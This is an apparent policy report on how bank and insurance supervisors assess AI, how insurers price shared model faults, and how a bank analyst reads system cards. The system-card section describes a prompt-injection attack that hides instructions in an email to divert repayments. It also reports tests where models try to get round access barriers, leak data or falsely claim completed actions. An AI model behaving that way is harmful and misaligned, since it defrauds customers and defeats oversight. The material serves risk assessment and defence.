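The guide is discretionary, and each state decides how much of it to adopt, so the 79% is the share of banks it could reach. Alabama has committed to using the guide in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026). On 4 November, its banking department recommended that banks compare their governance, policies and inventories with the guide beforehand. The OCC told national banks the same day that they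 need not assess themselves, so two neighbouring banks of the same size could receive opposite advice depending on whether the state or the OCC chartered them.

Other states have added their own guidance. Connecticut's banking department plans to review firms' AI systems and how firms govern them. National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision* reports that New York's financial regulator names frontier models as a technology that may change a firm's cyber risk. New York therefore treats these models as a threat even to firms that have not bought one. An examination that starts from a bank's inventory of AI uses could miss the models attackers use.

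### Training and legal reach

Federal and state supervisors coordinate their examinations through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. The council reported offering examiners several training opportunities on AI, including at its annual conference for technology examiners, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tandem sells compliance software to banks but has little reason to make this up. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has also set up an advisory group on AI with experts from universities, the financial industry and non-profit organisations.

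Both steps are useful, but neither is evidence that examiners can assess a frontier model. A conference session can teach examiners what prompt injection is, but it is unlikely to teach them to recognise that a test of 50 attempts is weak. An advisory group can improve the questions in a guide, though its members will not be present when a bank answers them.

A rough calculation shows why supervisors rely on generalists. The United States has about 4,300 banks, and state agencies supervise some 3,400 of them. If AI added two days to each examination, one round would take 6,800 working days, or about 31 people for a year, which is less than one person per state. Most states could not justify a team of AI specialists for that much work, and an agency with only one specialist would have none if that person resigned. The states could share a few specialists and send them only to banks where a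 generalist has found something in a high tier.

When AI comes from a vendor, examiners' legal powers matter as much as their skills. Federal bank supervisors can examine certain companies that provide services to banks, so they can sometimes go directly to the company that built a system. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, lacked this power when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, reviewed the oversight of AI in finance in May 2025. The GAO again recommended that Congress consider granting the power, and said the NCUA's guidance on model risk needed more detail.

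If a bank and a credit union bought the same AI agent to place fraud holds, the bank's supervisor might be able to inspect the vendor's tests and records. The credit union's examiner could only ask the credit union to request them from the vendor, which could decline. Credit unions tend to be small and to buy their technology, so checking vendors is where they most need an examiner's help.

### A community bank and a large bank

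The OCC counts any bank with less than $30 billion in assets as a community bank. Since January 2026, it has dropped examination requirements for these banks that came from its own policy rather than from law or regulation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). Examiners tailor their work to the bank and concentrate on material financial risks. The OCC has also said it will not criticise a bank solely for how often, or how broadly, it validates its models. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners may use the OCC's new AI framework at community banks but should adapt it to each bank's size, complexity and risk.

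This makes sense for a bank that uses AI only for internal notes, but less sense for the fraud-hold agent, which can harm a customer of a small bank as badly as a customer of a large one. The small bank is also less able to notice the harm. Suppose the agent decides on 200 held payments a month at a community bank and 80,000 at a large bank, and wrongly releases 1% at both. If the error rate doubles after an update, wrong releases at the large bank rise from 800 a month to 1,600, and the bank sees the problem within days. At the community bank, they rise from two to four, which could easily be chance.

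More diligence would not help the community bank much, because it has too few cases. The vendor, which serves hundreds of such banks, could pool their results and notice the change quickly. An examiner reviewing a small bank should therefore ask whether the vendor does this and whether it has to tell the bank what it finds.

The large bank's validators can also run several thousand past holds through the agent before launch, and its lawyers can insist on notice of new versions. The community bank may receive the agent as part of a routine software update, but it is just as accountable for the result.

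However, a bank's size is an imperfect guide to its ability to test AI products. A bank with $29 billion in assets counts as a community bank but may employ several data scientists. An examiner would learn more by asking who on staff could test the product than by checking the bank's size.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Many bankers and officials think the United States needs no new rules for banks' use of AI, as long as existing ones are applied promptly and competently. The OCC held a similar view in 2023, when it reminded banks that existing standards apply even where guidance does not mention AI (Fox Business, *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*, December 2023). The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for retail banks, told the White House's science office that the existing federal framework is well placed to handle AI (CBA, 2025). Harker (2026) likewise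 argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

They are right about the duties themselves. A bank must not mislead a customer about the cost of a loan, and it makes no legal difference whether an employee or a chatbot quoted the wrong rate. General duties also remain useful as technology changes. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2024 would have covered little of what the agents of 2026 do.

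The argument is strongest for cyberattacks. The break-ins at Mexican government agencies showed that standard measures can deal with many of the weaknesses that an attacker with AI exploits. A bank that already has to install patches mainly needs to install them sooner.

Applying a rule faster helps less when the bank does not know how to apply it. Suppose the president of a community bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' emails about loans. She knows that the answers must be accurate and that she has to oversee the vendor, but she does not know how many answers to check. If her staff check 30 and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 10%. They would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. A large bank has statisticians who know this, but her bank may well stop at 30, and a generalist examiner may accept the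 result.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In June, Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) said that banks must deal with the risks even without guidance. On these accounts, a small bank is in a hard position because it carries the full responsibility but has nobody to work out a method for dealing with the risks. Even CBA, which likes the existing framework, wants banks and examiners to have a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect.

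Small banks have some help. In February the Treasury published a glossary of AI terms and an AI risk framework, which *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) recommends to them. The OCC's framework would also give the president of a small bank some useful ideas. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it suggests limiting what a chatbot may say about fees and rates, verifying answers where mistakes would do more harm, and correcting errors promptly. But the OCC wrote it for examiners of national banks, so the president of a state-chartered bank may never see it.

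The framework is evidence that the old guidance was insufficient. The OCC leaves banks' duties unchanged, but it found enough differences in generative AI and agents to fill 16 components. Existing rules seem to state adequately what banks owe their customers, but they don't adequately explain how to check a chatbot. A bank that uses a checklist for credit models to do so will get an irrelevant answer.

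A supervisor could give better instructions without issuing regulations by publishing a few complete examples, such as how a bank with 60 employees tested a chatbot, how many answers it checked and what it did about the wrong ones. Shared testing might help even more. ABA Banking Journal reported on 24 November that the FDIC and CSBS had endorsed a new non-profit organisation that will set voluntary standards for products sold to banks and assess whether they are met. If the organisation covers AI products, one competent test of a chatbot could serve hundreds of small banks, though each would still have to check the answers about its own loans.

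## How insurers assess the AI they use and the AI they insure

Insurers have to assess AI because they use models themselves, for example to set prices or summarise claims, and because they may have to pay when a client's model causes a loss. A fault in an insurer's own claims model harms its customers and may bring a fine, but if thousands of its clients use the same faulty model, the combined losses could be more than the insurer can pay.

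### The questions for US insurers

In the United States, state departments supervise insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC writes model rules and examination guides but has limited power over its members. A commissioner told a 2025 meeting that the NAIC could not require states to pilot its new AI tool, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2025). About half the states have adopted the NAIC's bulletin on insurers' use of AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

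The tool is a set of questionnaires that examiners can add to an ordinary examination. It was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer at Faegre Drinker, said in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that regulators mostly want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". The draft the NAIC (2026) published on 31 August has four parts, called exhibits. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical AI tool that summarises medical reports for claims handlers.

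| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | What an examiner could learn about the summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, extent of use | The number of AI systems and models in each area, such as claims or pricing, and a list of models | Whether the insurer has listed it at all |
| B, governance | A narrative or checklist on how the insurer controls AI, including AI from vendors | Who approved it and who answers for it |
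| C, high-risk models | Name, version, developer, limitations, tests and date of the last test | Whether anyone has tested the current version |
| D, data | The types of data a model uses, such as medical records or aerial images, and their source | Which medical data it reads and who supplies them |

Examiners can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer makes little use of AI or uses it only where mistakes do little harm. This saves work, but which models get a closer look then depends largely on how the insurer classifies them.

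The summary tool might not get that closer look. In the August draft, a model has "direct consumer impact" if it makes a decision about a customer or suggests one to an employee. A model that only provides information is classed as "support". An insurer could reasonably put the summary tool in that category, because the claims handler still decides. But if the summary leaves out the sentence that proves a back injury came from the insured accident, the handler will probably refuse the claim. Examiners should therefore ask what employees read before they decide, as well as which models make recommendations.

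Exhibit C works better for a model the insurer built itself than for a frontier model inside a vendor's product. APRA found in Australia that firms often cannot see which model such a product contains or how the developer trained it, so the insurer may be unable to state the model's version or limitations. The date of the last test is more useful. If the insurer last tested the tool in February and the vendor changed the model in May, any examiner can see that the results are for a model the insurer no longer uses.

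### What the pilot found

Twelve states began piloting the tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added it to examinations already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Their regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences. The pilot was due to run until the end of September, though the NAIC expected some states to finish later.

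The clearest evidence that insurers' answers may not be comparable is that the NAIC had to rewrite some of its questions. In July, Coral Manning of Wisconsin's insurance department said that the definitions and the wording on materiality needed tightening (NAIC, 2026). The August draft distinguishes more clearly between an AI system and an AI model. An insurer that uses one frontier model for claims summaries, a customer chatbot and reading application forms has three systems but one model. If the question was vague, two such insurers with identical technology and the same risks could have answered "three" and "one".

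Insurers also seem to have little in writing about how they govern AI. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to the working group in August. The minutes, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), record that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said members were receiving differing responses and asked whether Imsirovic was seeing written procedures. Imsirovic replied that he mostly learned about governance in conversation and had not seen much documentation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human was in the loop. His remarks were based on AM Best's own contacts with insurers, and the agency does not collect this information systematically, so they support the regulators' impression but do not show how common the problem is.

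An insurer's claim that a human is in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless the insurer can show what that person does. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that, under this latest draft, examiners should consider whether reviewers can actually reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether figures such as the override rate show that the review works.

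A low override rate can mean that the tool works well or, as with the fraud-hold approvals, that nobody is checking carefully. Suppose claims handlers correct two of every 1,000 summaries. To find out which explanation is right, the insurer can have other employees compare a sample of the tool's summaries with the original medical reports. If they find serious errors in 30 of every 1,000, the handlers are catching at most one in 15.

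The pilot offers less evidence on whether examiners can judge the answers. The NAIC collected feedback from the states and surveyed the insurers, but its published plan did not include a test of the examiners. The NAIC could have given the same completed questionnaire to one examiner in each of the 12 states and compared their conclusions. If half had accepted an insurer's weak test of a chatbot, the NAIC would have known to train examiners to judge such tests.

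Skilled staff appear to be scarce. In December 2025, the working group discussed whether to write separate tools for examiners who review insurers' finances and those who review how insurers treat customers. Alex Romero of Alaska said the drafters had kept a single tool for now because regulators lacked resources (NAIC, 2026). The weekly meetings probably helped the 12 pilot states, but examiners in the other 38 will receive the questions without that experience.

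### Version 7.0

The industry influenced the final drafts. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, a letter for the American Council of Life Insurers, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) had asked for a streamlined tool that protected confidential information. Version 6.0 later drew more than 20 comment letters. According to Legal 500, version 7.0 allows examiners to leave out generalised linear models (the standard pricing formulas that combine factors such as a driver's age and type of car), other fixed formulas and rule-based systems. This seems sensible, because regulators already see these formulas in insurers' rate filings and need the time for models that are harder to check.

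Some other cuts are harder to defend. For example, insurers that complete the governance checklist can now name a team or contact instead of supplying a detailed list of their experts. An insurer could name its "model governance team" even if nobody on it has ever tested a language model. The narrative version still requires the list, so an examiner who wants to know about an insurer's staff should choose that version.

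Version 7.0 also has new questions that suit frontier models well. Examiners can ask whether a model's validators are independent of its developers, which changes trigger a new validation, and how the insurer learns about changes to a vendor's model. The working group kept questions about employees' unapproved use of AI and about when a general-purpose assistant becomes high-risk, although insurers objected that these could cover routine office tools. That objection has some force, but employees who use a general-purpose assistant to tidy emails can start using it to summarise claims without anyone buying new software.

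Examiners have to decide for themselves how much evidence to demand. Several commenters proposed formal standards of evidence, but the working group referred examiners to its existing handbooks. An examiner can ask for an insurer's test results but has no guidance on whether 40 test cases were enough.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14 to 17 November. Legal 500's article of 18 November still describes adoption as a plan. The tool will remain optional for states even after adoption.

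### Agents and supervisors abroad

Imsirovic said that insurers' agents were mostly in early pilots, often in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions. That may change quickly. He cited a UK AI Security Institute and Bank of England study of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents. The share of use going to tools that change something in another system, for example by editing a file, rose from about a quarter to 65% in 16 months. The number of servers that could make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers generally, so they show what insurers could easily connect to an agent but don't measure what insurers have done.

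An examiner also has to consider failures that could threaten the insurer itself. Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov compared a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that irreversibly deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage. The insurer can guard against the second failure with fairly ordinary measures, by denying the agent permission to delete records and keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. An examiner can check both measures without understanding the model.

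Supervisors elsewhere have relied more on general principles. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on the supervision of AI in July 2025. In August, EIOPA, the European insurance authority, issued an opinion on what national supervisors should expect of insurers, including human oversight, records and explanations that suit the risk. EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation found that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. These figures are old and cover all kinds of AI, not only frontier models.

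### What an insurer needs to price a client's AI

When an insurer covers a client's AI, it needs to estimate how often losses will happen (frequency), how large they will be (severity) and how likely they are to happen together (correlation). Car insurers can base these estimates on millions of past claims, but a frontier model may be a few months old, and its developer may replace it before the policy ends.

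Suppose an insurer covers 200 customer-service chatbots for a year, and one of them causes a claim of $100,000. The observed frequency is 0.5%, but with so little data the true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.013% to 2.75%. The annual premium needed to cover expected claims could be anywhere from about $13 to $2,750 per chatbot. More years of data would narrow the range if the chatbots stayed the same, but the vendors will change the models.

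The size of a loss depends mostly on what the client lets the model do. A chatbot that misquotes a delivery fee might cost a shop $20 per customer, while an agent built on the same model could pay a false invoice for $200,000. The risk can also change during the policy. Imsirovic pointed out that the same frontier models performed 59% better in the UK Institute's simulated cyberattacks when testers raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If a client gives its agent a larger computing budget or wider permissions, the system may become riskier than the one the insurer approved.

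It is also unclear who will finally pay for a loss. If a developer's fault harms a client's customers, the client's insurer may try to recover what it paid from the developer. But according to Mondaq, the liability of frontier developers is unresolved, and some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield. An insurer that expects to recover half its losses could charge much less than one that expects to recover nothing.

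### One fault and 3,000 claims

Correlation is the hardest of the three because one fault can affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients with AI agents, and each client has a 1% chance a year of a mistake that costs $100,000 and affects no other client. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million, or $1,000 per client. The number of claims will be between 70 and 130 in nearly every year, so the insurer can plan for them.

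Now suppose all the agents run on one developer's model, and there is a 2% chance each year that the developer releases a faulty update that causes a $100,000 loss at 30% of the clients. If that happened, the insurer would owe $300 million on 3,000 extra claims.

Averaged over many years, the shared fault costs $6 million a year, or $600 per client. Collecting $300 million at that rate would take 50 years, but the fault could occur in the first year, so the insurer must have the full amount available from the start. If investors want a return of 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them $24 million a year, or $2,400 per client. The premium rises from $1,000 to $4,000, before office costs and profit.

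Spreading clients across developers helps, but adding clients who use the same model does not. With 2,000 clients at each of five developers, a fault at one developer would lead to 600 claims totaling $60 million. If the insurer held enough money to cover one such fault a year, the premium would fall to about $2,080. In practice, clients are unlikely to be spread so evenly, since survey evidence from finance shows that many firms use OpenAI.

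The insurer could instead cap its total payout for any one shared fault at $50 million. The premium would then be about $1,500, but after a faulty update each affected client would receive only about $16,700 of its $100,000 loss. The policy would still be useful against a client's own mistakes, but would disappoint a client that expected full protection against the developer's.

### Who excludes AI and who covers it

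Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion was especially broad and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions, so a filing does not prove that an insurer has withdrawn cover.

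Other companies sell cover specifically for AI and ask for evidence first. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and reviews each model and its test results beforehand. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a product in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses the client's model before offering cover, and the policy can pay if a later drop in the model's performance causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover to an audit of the client's agents against its own standard, AIUC-1.

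Audits help insurers mainly with the client's own mistakes. If an auditor finds that a client's agent can pay any invoice without approval, the insurer can require a $5,000 limit, which reduces the likely loss. But an audit in March cannot reveal a fault that the developer introduces in June, so a bank or insurer that relies on a client's certificate should check its date and which version of the model it covers. And if 3,000 clients' agents all ran on the same model, auditing each one well would not make the clients' losses independent.

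### Lack of expertise or sound judgement

Insurers may be excluding AI because they do not understand it, or because they understand that they cannot pool the losses. In the worked example, greater expertise would lower the premium only slightly. Suppose skilled testers establish that the chance of a faulty update is 1% a year, not 2%. The expected cost of the shared fault falls from $600 to $300 per client, which reduces the premium from $4,000 to $3,700, but the insurer still needs $300 million in case the fault occurs.

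Experts would help more if they could show that the fault was extremely unlikely. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses expected only once in 200 years, so insurers might need less capital for a rarer fault. But nobody can show convincingly that a fault is that rare in a model that has existed for eight months and may have been updated several times.

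An executive at the insurance broker Aon similarly told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by an AI provider's mistake. Refusing unlimited cover for such mistakes is sensible, and insurers would probably still refuse it if they were better at testing AI.

Limited expertise better explains why an insurer would exclude every loss that involves AI. If one shop gives its chatbot an outdated price list, the mistake will not spread to other clients, and the insurer can pool it like many other business errors. A competent tester could find the outdated list in an afternoon. Some insurers cover such mistakes after testing, which suggests that they are insurable, although these products are too new to show whether the premiums are high enough.

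Insurers have other reasons for a broad exclusion. After a claim, establishing whether the client or the developer caused the fault may take months, and a policy that covered only the client's mistakes would lead to disputes. An insurer may also exclude AI from its general policy to sell the cover separately at a suitable price. According to Mondaq, the industry is still deciding how far to cover AI risks.

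Insurers that exclude AI from new policies still need to assess it. Many existing policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may already be covering losses it has never priced. An accountant's professional liability policy, for example, may well cover an error in a tax return whether the accountant or a language model made it. To estimate this exposure, the insurer has to know which clients use AI, what they use it for, and whose models they use.

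The NAIC's August draft would not show supervisors an insurer's exposure to the AI it insures, because in Exhibit A the insurer counts only the AI it uses in underwriting, claims and other operations. An insurer could report just two low-risk models of its own while insuring thousands of clients' agents. California's new solvency rules may reveal more of this exposure, because insurers there will have to assess how AI and other risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

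A supervisor could ask each insurer for the most it would have to pay if one developer's model failed at every client using it. If an insurer with $2 billion of capital has covered 6,000 users of the same model for up to $1 million each, the total is $6 billion, three times its capital. Few faults would cause the maximum loss at every client, but an examiner with no knowledge of AI could see that the figure deserves attention. To calculate it, the insurer has to ask clients which model they use, and many clients will first have to ask their vendors.

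## A worked example of reading a system card in a bank's risk team

An imaginary mid-sized bank receives 2,000 customer emails a day. It wants an AI assistant to read each email and draft a reply, which an employee will check and send. A software vendor offers a product built on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, and can also supply a version that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The bank's third-party risk analyst knows contracts and outsourcing rules but has no training in AI.

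Her main source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. She also uses OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which helps where the two companies tested different things or the same thing differently.

### What a system card contains

System cards grew out of model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's purpose and test results that a group of mostly Google researchers proposed in 2019. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023. Both names are still sometimes used for the same document. Anthropic records in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it replaced "model card" with "system card" on page 13.

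System cards have become long. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to Adrian and colleagues. OpenAI writes less, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called its card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But important results are easy to miss in a long card. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who was more excited about Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than about its other scores, but admitted that the result, which is on page 73, was "a bit buried in the system card".

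The analyst therefore reads the executive summary to see which parts of the card matter to the bank. Then, rather than reading the whole card, she searches it for "prompt injection", "hallucination" (the usual word for a model's false statements), "safeguards" and "limitations".

| Part of the Opus 5.5 card | What Anthropic tested | Value for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research, and misalignment (a model acting against people's intentions) | Low |
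| Cyber | Ability to attack software, and the safeguards against misuse | Indirect |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, users' wellbeing, bias | Some, because customers in financial distress write to their bank |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of the model as an agent, and prompt injection | High |

She also checks the change log, if there is one, because developers revise cards after publication. OpenAI changed the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September. One change corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another removed a chart that OpenAI thought confusing. Some corrections affect how far a reader can trust a score. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of a well-known reasoning benchmark. It later corrected this, because the training data had also included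 the public test questions. The card's chart had shown scores on those test questions, so Anthropic replaced them with scores from a separate set that the model had not trained on. The analyst saves a dated copy of each card, since the online version may have changed by the time an auditor asks what she relied on.

### Matching the card to the product

The vendor's brochure describes the assistant only as "powered by Claude", which could mean any of several models. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 60 days later, and results for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. The analyst asks for the exact model name, which is claude-opus-5-5 on Anthropic's own platform, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). She also asks whether the vendor buys the model from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft,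 which all offer it.

Developers who use Opus 5.5 can also adjust how much effort it puts into a task, and Help Net Security notes that performance may vary with the setting. OpenAI reports several of its Astra results at maximum reasoning effort. A vendor that pays for every word the model produces has a reason to choose a lower setting, and the bank would then be buying the model in a form its developer had not tested.

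A card can still be useful when the difference is small. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI treats that model's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing power, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. The analyst can apply the same rule and ask the vendor why a different setting would not matter for customer emails.

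Some emails may also go to a different model, because Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A customer who forwards a suspicious message and asks whether the link is safe might trigger this. That is more likely for now, because Anthropic says it has temporarily widened its safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Forwarded scams are among the emails most likely to contain hidden instructions, so the bank could be sending its most dangerous emails to the more vulnerable model. The analyst adds Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 to her reading and asks the vendor how often rerouting happens.

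The safeguards in a test can matter more than the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as an agent that uses a web browser, no prompt injection succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder reports that this holds only with Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% on Sonnet 5, another Claude model. If the vendor's product has no comparable protection, the analyst should ignore the result of zero successful attacks.

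The mismatch can also make a product look worse than it is. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A bank may therefore be better protected than the results suggest, but only if its vendor's product includes those safeguards.

Comparisons between developers need the same check. OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 on dozens of tests. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that on some of them, including the ExploitGym attack benchmark, the Claude scores come from Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safety filters. Most customers cannot buy Mythos. OpenAI discloses its use in a footnote, so a buyer who reads only the main table would miss it.

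### Results the bank can set aside

Much of the summary concerns weapons and AI research. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. It also judges that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff. The bank's assistant will answer questions about overdrafts, so the analyst can write "not relevant to this use" beside these capability thresholds without understanding the biology.

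She should still note which safeguards follow from these results, because safeguards can interfere with ordinary work. A farmer's email asking for a loan to buy pesticide could conceivably set off a biology filter. The bank can check for this by including a few such emails in its own tests.

A high cyber rating is also a reason to ask what the vendor would do if a government restricted the model, even if the bank only wants help with emails. The US directive that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 in June followed concern about the model's ability to find flaws in software. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own policy, while Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. The companies apply different definitions, so these statements don't establish which model is more dangerous.

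### Results that bear on customer emails

Prompt injection is the most relevant danger because anyone can send the bank an email. An attacker might use white text to hide an instruction in an attachment, telling the assistant to give the customer a new account number for loan repayments. If an employee sends the draft without noticing the changed number, the customer's repayments go to the attacker.

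In the summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes that the model "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement, drops the "similarly" and calls the model more resistant. The analyst quotes the card because it is more cautious. The card's next sentence adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. She has to establish from the detailed section whether such instructions could arrive in a customer's email. If they could, this finding matters more to the bank than the favourable one before it.

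For each result she wants to use, she records who ran the test, how many cases it covered and under what conditions it was run. The Opus 5 results are useful background because Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with that model, but she must not present them as results for Opus 5.5.

| Result | Who ran the test, and on what | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts | Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | Older model; coding, software tools and computer screens |
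| Astra: 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI with Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Protected version of the model; different set of attacks |
| Opus 5.5: tries to get round its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 | Anthropic, about 2,000 scenarios | Relative figure, without the underlying rates |
| Astra: 1.4% unauthorised messages to outsiders | OpenAI, simulated workplaces that include email | Deliberately difficult tasks; number of tasks not in the table |

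The details of the Opus 5 test come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), and the 85% figure comes from Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*. Both are news reports about Anthropic's results, so the analyst should check the figures against Anthropic's own text before relying on them.

The analyst should be wary of concluding from the table that Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection about four times as well as Astra, because the two models were tested on different sets of attacks. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested on both sets, and its results differ by seven points. Attackers succeeded against it 20.0% of the time in the comparison with Opus 5 and 27.0% of the time in the comparison with Astra. Both figures are for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The analyst can still compare Opus 5 with Sol,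 or Astra with Sol, because each pair faced the same attacks.

The 85% reduction has a different weakness, because it doesn't show how often either model tried to get round its instructions. The rate could have fallen from 20% of scenarios with Opus 5 to 3% with Opus 5.5, or from 1% to 0.15%. A bank would regard these very differently, so the analyst looks for the actual rates.

OpenAI's workplace tests come closest to the bank's intended use. OpenAI placed its models in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave Astra a policy listing the actions that need a person's approval, the rate fell to 3.0%.

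That average does not show the result a bank should care about most. With the policy in place, Astra still sent data where it should not go 4.5% of the time, slightly more than the 4.3% without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the policy clearly did not solve the problem. A bank can do more by limiting what data the assistant can access. An assistant that can see only one customer's email and the public fee list cannot reveal another customer's balance, whatever an attacker writes.

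Another test measured how often OpenAI's models tried to get round a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra tried in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol. OpenAI says that the test mostly concerned low-stakes situations and that additional controls would probably stop many of these attempts. The analyst concludes that she should not rely on a written instruction alone to keep a model out of customer records.

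The other main danger is false statements, because an assistant that invents a fee can mislead a customer even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI tested Astra on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and found substantially fewer errors than with Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult and that the error rates do not apply to normal use. The rates would not apply to the bank's assistant either, because the ChatGPT users were not asking about the bank's fees. Any accuracy score in the Opus 5.5 card would have the same limitation.

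She can still adapt the test methods. OpenAI gave its models a task that needed a web search while the search tool was not working, then counted how often they failed to mention this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The bank can copy the experiment by disconnecting the assistant from the fee list and asking about the cost of a foreign transfer. A good draft would leave the fee for the employee to fill in. OpenAI also looked for false reports of completed actions, and the bank can check whether the assistant writes "I have cancelled your card" when it is unable to cancel cards.

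### Two calculations

The bank's staff grade 300 drafts and find no serious errors. An assistant that occasionally makes serious errors could quite possibly produce 300 drafts without one, so the analyst can't conclude that this assistant makes none. (The numbers in this section's two calculations are invented, except those in the check on Opus 5.)

If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 drafts would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so the test rules out rates above about 1% but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of drafts tested gives the same answer (3 ÷ 300 = 1%). At 2,000 emails a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 drafts with serious errors every day.

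The shortcut works only when there are no failures. If the staff had found three errors in 300 emails, the measured rate would be 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The shortcut also requires the test emails to resemble the ones the assistant will receive. If the staff made the 300 emails by changing the names in 30 templates, the result is closer to 30 tests than to 300.

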